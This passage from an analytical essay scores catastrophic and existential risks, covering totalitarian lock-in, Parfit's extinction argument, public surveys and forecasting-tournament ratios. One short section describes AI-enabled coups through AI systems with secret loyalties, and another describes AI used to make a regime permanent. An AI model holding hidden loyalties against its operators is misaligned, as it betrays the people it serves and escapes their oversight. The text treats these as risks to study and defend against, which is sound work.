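The regime becomes as bad as the war after about 83 years (200 ÷ 2.4). On these figures, each year of the regime is as bad as 60 million deaths.

The 30% is an invented figure, and the other inputs are rough. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the sum | Years until the regime matches the war |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Welfare falls by only 10% | 250 |
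| Welfare falls by 60% | 42 |
| The regime rules 4 billion people | 167 |
| Each person killed loses 20 years | 42 |
| Each person killed loses 60 years | 125 |

If all the inputs are changed to make the regime less harmful (a 10% loss of welfare, 4 billion subjects and 60 years lost per death), it would have to last 750 years to do as much harm as the war. With the opposite changes, it would have to last about 21. Under all these assumptions, a worldwide regime that lasted 12 years would do less harm than the war, and one that lasted 1,000 years would do more. The other inputs change the break-even duration by a factor of about 36, but the regime's actual duration could be anything from a few years to millions. With the original inputs, a regime that lasted a million years would be 12,000 times as bad as the war.

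The war would also leave fewer people to have children. If a rater counts people who are never born as a loss, and the population grows back from 3.2 billion to 8.2 billion at 1% a year, the shortfall adds up to about 270 billion years of life. The regime would have to last about 113 years to match that loss.

A larger disagreement is whether harm matters less when it happens later. Bostrom assumes that it doesn't. If a year of life instead loses 2% of its value for each year it lies in the future, the war's harm is about 137 billion years, and a regime that never ended would do only 120 billion years of harm. Permanence therefore hardly matters at that rate. At a rate of 1%, the regime's harm would match the war's after about 116 years.

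The sum also assumes that small losses to many people can outweigh the death of one. Some people reject that and would rate the war as worse however long the regime lasted. Their objection is strongest when the loss of welfare is mild, and weaker when the regime tortures and imprisons people, because many of its victims then suffer extreme harms.

Martin's scores look low to anyone who accepts the sum. If the war deserves the 7 he gives "Catalytic Conflict", and each severity point doubles the harm, then a worldwide regime that lowered welfare by 30% would deserve a 4 if it lasted about 10 years, a 6 after 42 years and a 10 after 667. If each point stood for ten times as much harm, the regime would deserve a 6 after only 8 years. Scores of 4 to 6 fit regimes that collapse within a lifetime, or regimes that may never become as total as described in the stories.

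Over long periods, duration also matters more than cruelty. A mild worldwide regime that lowered welfare by 10% for 10,000 years would cause a loss equal to 8 trillion years of life, over 30 times as much as a harsh one that lowered it by 60% for 50 years. "Authoritarian Pivotal Act" should therefore score at least as high as "2084" if a superintelligence makes the regime much more likely to be permanent.

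### Why past regimes ended

The main totalitarian regimes of the last century either fell quickly or stopped being totalitarian. In extracts from his chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in under thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

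He asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If totalitarian rule always decays, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If these regimes declined by chance, later rulers might learn how to avoid the same decline.

Caplan's own explanation is a dilemma over succession. A regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders share the founder's commitment. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to them, which may destroy those leaders' faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no outside rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated. He concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

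In Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits this involves guesswork. He also warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used to justify such a government, which is roughly what happens in "Freedom in Security".

One reader of the Econlib extracts argued that governments already ignore constitutional limits, and that a world government's subjects would have nowhere else to go. Another replied that a carefully planned world government would be harder to corrupt, because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. The reply is weak because a ruler can just as easily blame internal enemies or terrorists, as the alliance in "Freedom in Security" does.

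Caplan's later comments complicate his view of outside influence. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, he discusses a claim from the forbidden book in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that meeting foreigners would break the citizens' morale. He doubts that such contact would seriously endanger the system and thinks the leaders are more likely paranoid. This may be compatible with his chapter, since a loss of faith would affect policy if it reached future leaders but might not if it were confined to ordinary citizens.

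Caplan says in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on Econlib, that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, so the worst period lasts until the founding generation has died. If that is generally true, the harm per year should fall over time. A regime that lowered welfare by 30% for its first 30 years and by 5% afterwards would need about 350 years to match the war in the calculation above, compared with 83 years if the loss stayed at 30%.

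### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

A permanent regime would need an extremely low chance of falling in any one year. If that chance stays constant at 1.2%, the regime lasts about 83 years on average. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly chance of falling must be below about 0.07%. For a million years, it must be below 1 in 1.4 million, which is far lower than any government in history has achieved.

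Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such stability possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They review the main reasons governments have fallen or changed, and suggest how each might disappear.

| Source of change | Past example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
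| Foreign powers | The defeat of Nazi Germany | A world government |
| Ageing and death | Reform after Stalin and Mao | Longer human lives, or AI systems that do not age |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press and Protestantism | A ruler too dominant for any invention to help rivals enough |
| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers who turn against the government | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and police |

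The first of the argument's three steps is to preserve the founders' values exactly. An institution could store detailed records of the founders' wishes, or AI minds that had studied those wishes, and keep copies in many places. Computers can correct random errors by comparing the copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

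Next, the institution has to keep acting on those values. People have their own desires, but AI systems could do all the essential work, and supervisors could test them in thousands of simulated situations. For difficult decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI system that had no chance to drift from the original values. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority.

The last step is to prevent disruption. An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a rival power. Copies of itself in many places would protect it from local accidents, and energy sources that don't need sunlight would keep it running through a disaster that darkened the sky. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's powers set up and armed such an institution,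 it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

They consider the first and last steps solid but are less sure about the middle one. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue chosen goals, and new experiences might slowly change an AI system's values. An institution could avoid some of this by banning philosophy or even technological progress, but it would then stagnate. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

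The institution would not need all of this at once. It might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. This answers the objection that no dictator could build a perfect system on the first attempt, but it also gives opponents those early decades to act.

There is also evidence that longer lives for leaders would not greatly prolong their rule. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators apparently lose power before old age would end their rule. But a regime can survive its dictator's fall, so this finding is weaker evidence about how long regimes would last than about how long individual rulers would.

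Martin mostly doubts that a regime could gain worldwide power. No totalitarian state has ever ruled the world, technology spreads between countries, and several powers might develop advanced AI at about the same time. He thinks a country might need the equivalent of a 100-year lead or more in military technology to conquer the others. *AGI and Lock-in* does little to answer these doubts, because its last step starts with an institution that is already dominant, and it claims that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. But it gives good reasons to think that a worldwide regime with loyal AI could last, which supports a high severity score even if the plausibility score stays low.

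Work on AI-enabled coups addresses how a small group could take power in the first place. *Here Are The Pathways* draws on Davidson and colleagues (2025) and lists four mechanisms: AI systems with secret loyalties, AI systems with open loyalties, better surveillance, and AI that faithfully serves bad values. A secretly loyal system has a hidden objective that favours someone other than its apparent operators. If an army depended on such systems, a plotter would no longer need thousands of soldiers to obey.

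The proposed defences include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, protecting the process that trains them, and regulating surveillance. *Here Are The Pathways* finds the threat convincing but acknowledges that there has been little empirical work on it. A coup would give the plotters control of only one country, at least at first. Evidence that coups are becoming easier should therefore raise the plausibility of a dictatorship more than its severity, unless that country is already strong enough to dominate the others.

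### How many deaths is lock-in worth?

The Delphi rubric rates "authoritarian lock-in" as equivalent to more than 1 million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that 100 million might be closer. If each death means 40 lost years of life and totalitarian rule lowers welfare by 30%, the equivalent durations of that rule are as follows.

| Deaths | Worldwide regime | Regime in a country of 50 million |
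|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 days | 2.7 years |
| 100 million | 20 months | 267 years |
| 5 billion | 83 years | 13,000 years |

The higher anchor is reasonable for a national dictatorship lasting centuries. It is far too low for a worldwide regime lasting even one lifetime, and no number of deaths is high enough for one that never ends. Nobody can convert "lock-in" into deaths without first stating its reach and duration.

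The survey's time limit also makes scoring harder, because experts estimated outcomes by 2030, but a regime that locked itself in by then would do nearly all of its harm later. Even five years of worldwide rule would equal 300 million deaths in the sum above. Level 5 has no upper limit, so an expert who counted only those five years would choose the same level as one who counted the following centuries.

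The choice of anchor therefore matters little for placing a clear case of worldwide lock-in, but it does affect how to interpret the results. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. Power centralization stood at 11% even with mitigations. A separate level for lock-in would show how much of that 11% comes from fears of permanent rule rather than lesser harms.

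### "Hell on Earth" and the top of the scale

Permanent rule can also be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses Ord's term "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" for a regime that lasts for ever. It accepts that such a future might be as bad as extinction or worse. Martin says the same of the most extreme totalitarian outcomes, but his clearest example is "Hell on Earth", which he classes as decay because it doesn't require anyone to seize power.

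In that story, extremist groups use AI to find vulnerable people and surround them with propaganda that presents hardship as purifying. The ideas gradually enter mainstream politics, governments remove legal protections, and atrocities follow. Martin points out that romantic militarism before the First World War, fascism and Salafi jihadism each spread to tens or hundreds of millions of people mostly without forced conversion. He gives the story a plausibility score of only 2, because it requires very effective persuasion tools and either a group determined to spread such values or some built-in advantage that helps those values spread.

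Martin gives the scenario a severity score of 8. The score is high because the ideology could lead to suffering on the scale of an s-risk if it persisted as technology advanced. It is lower than the score for a scenario that results in extinction because the values might fade.

The earlier calculation shows when this is reasonable. If people who never come to exist count as a loss, extinction means losing 8 billion years of ordinary life for each year that humanity would otherwise have survived. For a life worse than not existing, the loss of welfare is more than 100%. If it is 150%, a regime over 8 billion people causes a loss equivalent to 12 billion years of ordinary life for each year it lasts. If the regime ended after 1,000 years and people then recovered fully, the total loss would be 12 trillion years, and the loss from extinction would exceed that after 1,500 years. If the regime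 never ended, the loss would always be one and a half times the loss from extinction.

The score therefore depends on both the chance that the ideology lasts and the amount of suffering if it does. If the permanent outcome were 1.5 times as bad as extinction and had a 20% chance of happening, its expected harm would be 30% of the harm of extinction, and a score below extinction would make sense. However, a civilization that spread into space might contain many more suffering beings than the Earth can hold. If the permanent outcome were 100 times as bad as extinction, even a 2% chance of it would give an expected harm twice that of extinction.

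Martin's scale cannot rank endless torture as worse than extinction, because either one, if certain, would score 10. Moving extinction down the scale would fix this. But if each point stood for ten times as much harm and the worst future were 1,000 times as bad as extinction, extinction would drop to 7, and every lesser disaster would have to fit into the six levels below it.

Extending the scale upwards would put that future at 13 without changing the existing scores. But the figure of 1,000 depends on how much suffering outweighs how much happiness. People who give suffering special weight would choose a much higher figure than those who treat the two as equal and opposite, and some people would deny that any such future is worse than extinction.

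Raters would not have to agree on a figure if they recorded the chance of an outcome worse than extinction as a separate entry. "2084" and "Silent Strings" would also need this entry, because Martin thinks extreme versions of both could become s-risks.

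## Where catastrophic harm becomes existential

Many severity scales leave a gap between disasters that humanity recovers from and those it does not. The best-known argument for a large gap comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and extinction. Peace is the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war or between the war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was greater.

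Parfit's answer affects severity scores. On a scale with equal steps from 0 for peace to 10 for extinction, someone who counts only deaths gives the 99% war a 9.9, but someone who agrees with Parfit has to score it below 5.

### What the argument assumes

Parfit's conclusion depends on three premises: that future lives matter, that there may be a great many of them, and that the survivors of the 99% war would probably recover. A short calculation shows how the premises work together. Let

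- *P* be the number of people alive now
- *N* be the number of people who would live later if humanity survived and prospered
- *w* be the weight of one future life compared with one present life
- *q* be the chance that the survivors recover.

For simplicity, suppose that the whole future is lost if they don't. The expected losses are then

war: 0.99*P* + (1 − *q*)*wN*

extinction: *P* + *wN*.

The first difference is the loss from the war. The second is what extinction adds to it, 0.01*P* + *qwN*. The second is greater when

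(2*q* − 1)*wN* > 0.98*P*.

If the chance of recovery is 50% or less, the left side is zero or negative, and Parfit's claim fails however large the future might be. In that case, the war has already destroyed at least half of the expected future. The earlier evidence on recovery makes a chance above 50% plausible, though a war that killed 99% of people would be far worse than any projected for present arsenals.

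If recovery has a 99% chance, the condition becomes *wN* > *P*, which means that future lives must together matter more than the 8.2 billion people alive today. Bostrom estimates that humanity could have at least 10^16 future lives, and he calls this estimate conservative. With that many lives, the condition holds even if a future life has a millionth of the weight of a present one.

### Objections to the premises

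On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so *w* is zero and the first difference is 99 times the second. Extinction is still terrible on these views because it kills everyone. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) note in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that extinction is objectionable under some ethical theories only insofar as it causes widespread suffering.

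These views have the uncomfortable implication that humanity's disappearance would be no loss at all if everyone freely chose to have no children and lived contentedly to the end. Critics also ask why it would be wrong to create a child certain to live in torment if it is not good to create a happy one. A common reply is that the tormented child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never conceived has none. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply works.

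Someone who rejects the first premise and gives no weight to the welfare of people who might have been born could still count extinction as a great loss, because it would also end languages, sciences and traditions that people have worked on for centuries. But they would have to say how many deaths that loss is equal to, and Parfit's calculation doesn't help with that.

Others doubt that the future is large. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of about one in six per century, humanity would last another six centuries on average. At roughly 13 billion births a century, that is about 78 billion people rather than 10^16. Parfit's claim still holds if future lives have full weight, since it then requires only a 55% chance of recovery. If a future life has a tenth the weight of a present one, the claim fails even if recovery is certain.

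The future might also be large but not good. If happy and miserable lives balanced out, *w* would average zero. If misery predominated, *w* would be negative, and extinction would be better than recovery. Raters who take s-risks seriously have particular reason to consider this. Parfit's claim therefore depends on a forecast of the quality of life centuries from now, and nobody has good evidence for one.

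### How people judge the three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion using different wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also changed the middle outcome to kill 80% of people instead of 99%, which made recovery more believable.

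Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Most ranked "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst, and those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The main samples, 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, were split at random among five versions of the question. The table gives the share who thought, like Parfit, that the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater.

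| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors recover and have a long, very happy future | 77% | 67% |

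Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no further prompting. One reason may be that they focus on immediate suffering. Schubert and colleagues expected participants to do this less in the zebra version, where the victims were animals, and in the sterility version, where nobody died. More participants did see extinction as uniquely bad in these versions, but the sterility result is weaker because the difference in the American sample was not statistically significant.

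The reminder about the long term said only that survivors might recover and that extinction would leave no future. It roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, so many participants had apparently not considered the long term before. The last version told participants that recovery was certain and that the future would be long and happy. This comes close to stating Parfit's premises and asking whether people accept his conclusion, and most did. But this version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the prospect of a happy future.

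Two smaller groups answered only the first and last versions. Among Oxford students, 37% agreed with Parfit without prompting and 77% did after reading about the happy future. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%. These participants came from newsletters and social media groups on the subject, and only 65 of them answered the final question. People who work on severity scales may therefore start from a different judgement than their readers.

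In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a 1-to-7 scale, close to the midpoint. The public seems unsure about the premise Parfit's argument most depends on.

More recent work by Coleman and colleagues suggests that people consider more than immediate deaths. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who would die. People may hold these reasons but not apply them when a question presents percentages of deaths.

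Agreeing that extinction is severe also has surprisingly little effect on people's priorities. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues.

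### One death toll on either side of the line

Suppose two nuclear wars each kill 5 billion people. After the first, ports, power stations and universities in the Southern Hemisphere keep working, and the world recovers within two centuries. After the second, the survivors never regain industry. The first war is a global catastrophe and the second is an existential one, even though their death tolls might still be identical ten years after the fighting.

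Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a low chance of recovery from an AI disaster is not the same as an irreversible collapse, just as a low chance of survival is not the same as extinction. A failure to recover by a particular date also does not prove that a collapse is permanent. Someone living in Rome in the year 1000 could reasonably, but wrongly, have thought the city's decline permanent.

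Any deadline would therefore misclassify some disasters. Suppose a rater calls a collapse existential if the population has not recovered after 200 years. If 1.7 billion people survived and their numbers grew by 0.5% a year, the population would take about 315 years to return to today's level. The rater would call the collapse existential even though the population eventually recovered.

Harm can also be existential when few people die, or none. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going.

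Nobody can observe during a disaster whether it is existential, so a rater can only estimate the chance that the loss will be permanent.

### Probabilities from a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, and published the results in 2023. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

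The tournament organizers avoided having to judge whether harm is permanent by defining catastrophe and extinction in terms of population. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe.

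Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The table shows this ratio, calculated from the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI come from a summary by the Institute and Rose Hadshar, and those for engineered pathogens come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

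| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

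The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Which danger ranks first therefore depends on whether a rater sets the threshold at catastrophe or extinction. The difference also matters for rating severity, because by their figures an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

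Forecasters who thought extinction from nuclear war unlikely pointed out that the main targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere and that people live in places nobody has a reason to bomb, such as the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands. Those who doubted that AI would cause extinction similarly argued that an AI system would gain little from hunting down scattered communities. Others replied that it might use up resources people need or make the environment uninhabitable. Unlike a nuclear war, which stops affecting survivors once the soot clears, an AI system could continue to endanger them.

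The table also shows where the experts and superforecasters disagreed. The gap between them on extinction is the gap on catastrophe multiplied by the gap on the ratio:

- nuclear weapons: 2 × 3.7 = 7.4
- engineered pathogens: 3.75 × 27 ≈ 100
- AI: 5.6 × 1.4 ≈ 7.9

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen, and much less over whether it would lead to extinction. Whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction was their main disagreement about engineered pathogens. The 10% derived earlier from Ord's estimates for an engineered pandemic falls between the superforecasters' 1.3% and the experts' 33%, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

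For nuclear weapons, the Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. The dispute over soot therefore affects estimates of the chance of extinction as well as the death toll.

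### What the ratios leave out

A ratio of two medians is not the median forecaster's ratio. Suppose three people give these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 4% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 40% |

Dividing the median forecasts, 0.5% by 4%, gives 12.5%, whereas the median of the three ratios is 40%. Measuring the size of this error in the tournament would require the individual forecasts.

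The tournament's definitions also make the ratios less reliable. A slow decline could end in extinction without killing 10% of people in any five years, and a catastrophe in 2095 could lead to extinction after 2100. More importantly, the extinction category omits permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse with millions of survivors, so the true chance that a catastrophe becomes existential could be well above the ratios. On the other hand, Rodriguez thinks between 100 and 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth, so a world with 4,000 survivors could still recover even though the tournament would count it as extinct.

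Some panels were also very small. Thirteen nuclear experts gave forecasts, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey that produced the 33% figure. The organizers kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of team discussions because discussion might have produced dangerous ideas, so nobody had to write down their reasoning. Williams warns that the biorisk experts may not be representative of their field, since the organizers had sought out some people interested in existential risk.

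Tiny probabilities are also hard to estimate. For the superforecasters, the nuclear ratio rises from 0.2% for 2030 to 0.5% for 2050 and 1.9% for 2100, and the AI ratio rises from 1% to 4% to 18% over the same dates. More capable AI in later decades could explain the rise in the AI ratio. The rise in the nuclear ratio is harder to explain unless forecasters expected far deadlier arsenals, and it may only show that people struggle to tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

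Since nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth who did this best were less worried about AI. Their median forecasts give ratios of about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, compared with 18% and 25% for the full groups. It is unclear whether they judged the risk better or were only better at predicting other people's answers, and they included just 16 superforecasters and five experts.

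### The panels' record on AI since 2022

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

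| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how soon AI will become powerful, and a weaker reason to trust them less on the ratio, which concerns how a catastrophe would end. But if the ratio rises with the abilities of AI systems, faster progress would mean reaching the higher figures for 2100 sooner.

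A survey after the tournament, which asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, gives some idea of how much timing matters. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The summary gives no matching figures for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the ratio would have risen too.

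The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, partly because the experts were even more wrong about some climate technologies. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, and the forecasters who have been right so far include both optimists and pessimists about extinction.

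Opinions have continued to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 its current panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected in summer 2025. Agreement is still limited. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, median forecasts of AI's performance on a hard programming test in 2030 were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of it. The 2022 ratios are best treated as a record of what informed people believed before most of the progress that surprised them.

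### Three ways to score the same war

A scale can treat the line between catastrophic and existential harm in several ways. The example here is a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, leaves 3.2 billion alive and has a 1% chance of causing permanent loss, the figure calculated earlier from Ord's estimate.

#### A single score with a jump

The simplest solution is to keep one number and leave a gap below the top score. Suppose recoverable disasters score 1 for 10,000 deaths and one more point for each tenfold increase. The war then scores 6.7, which rounds to 7. Permanent loss scores 10, and no certainly recoverable outcome scores 8 or 9.

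There is a good practical reason for the gap. Grey and Segerie argue that people can learn from a catastrophe and build better safeguards, unless the catastrophe is existential. The gap also keeps the list of scenarios short and in a single order.

The difficulty comes when the scenario doesn't say whether humanity recovers. Averaging the points gives

(0.99 × 7) + (0.01 × 10) = 7.03,

so the chance of permanent loss practically disappears. Averaging the harm can give a very different result. If the loss of the future means the loss of 10^16 lives, permanent loss is 2 million times as bad as the war. A 1% chance of it makes the expected harm about 20,000 times the harm of the deaths alone, and if the three points from 7 to 10 stand for that factor of 2 million in equal multiplicative steps, the war scores 9. For someone who counts only people alive today, extinction is just 1.6 times as bad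 as the war, and the score stays at 7.

Raters who agree about every fact could therefore publish different scores, such as a 7 and a 9. A single score is usable only if the rater states how large the jump is. Otherwise the score has the same ambiguity as Martin's ten-point scale.

#### Two scores

A rater could instead report the harm done and the chance that the loss is permanent. The war's entry would be "5 billion deaths; 1% chance of permanent loss". The second figure should have a range, because the earlier estimates ran from 0.2% to 10%, depending on how likely the war is and whose judgement one uses.

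Readers can then apply their own view of the future. Compare the war with a pandemic like the one in "21st Century Visigoths", which kills 4.1 billion people, and give the pandemic a 10% chance of permanent loss. The war has the higher toll and the pandemic the higher chance of permanence. If *F* is the value of the lost future, measured in billions of present lives, the pandemic is worse when

4.1 + 0.1*F* > 5 + 0.01*F*,

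or when *F* is greater than 10. Someone who thinks that losing the whole future is worse than 10 billion deaths should rank the pandemic higher. Someone who gives future people no weight should rank the war higher. With one combined score, neither reader could tell whether the ranking followed from their own values.

This method's weakness is its second score, which is mostly guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute lists earlier estimates of the probability that nuclear war causes extinction or a comparable outcome over roughly the next century. They range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. Using two scores doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but does keep it separate from the death toll, about which much more is known. The method also needs a measure of harm other than deaths for totalitarian rule.

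#### Separate entries for survival, civilization and agency

Permanent loss can take several forms, and Sienicki and Sienicki would keep them apart. They describe the state of humanity with three entries:

- whether people survive
- whether civilization retains enough capacity for a viable future
- whether people have meaningful influence over its direction.

For each entry, the scheme also includes the probability of avoiding a permanent loss if the event occurs. The scheme was designed for AI, but it can describe a war. The probabilities below are invented to be consistent with an overall chance of about 1%.

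| Entry | State ten years after the war | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 3.2 billion people alive | 0.1% |
| Civilization | Industry and research gone from much of the Northern Hemisphere, still working in parts of the Southern | 0.7% |
| Agency | Survivors govern themselves, many of them under emergency rule | 0.5% |

The overall chance of an existential catastrophe is between 0.7%, if the three losses overlap completely, and 1.3%, if they never occur together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each loss, because that assumes the losses are independent. The error would be small here, but it grows with the probabilities. If each loss had a 30% chance, the overall chance could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and assuming independence would give 66%.

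This description is the most useful of the three for deciding what to protect because, unlike a score of 7, it lets a planner match each measure to the entry it improves. Food reserves and remote refuges mainly improve the first entry. Stored knowledge, spare machine parts and surviving research centres improve the second, and legal limits on emergency powers improve the third.

Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme is the least useful for ranking, and they say that its entries are not a numerical measure of severity. A war that scores badly on civilization and a dictatorship that scores badly on agency cannot be ranked until someone decides whether civilization or agency matters more.

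The entry for agency also has a gap, because Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence is divided among people. Under a permanent world dictator, a few humans would still have complete control over civilization's direction, so a rater could record that human agency had survived. Raters would have to record how many people can change the direction of their society, not only whether anyone can. Some of the totalitarian scenarios required a separate entry for outcomes worse than extinction, and this scheme would need one too.
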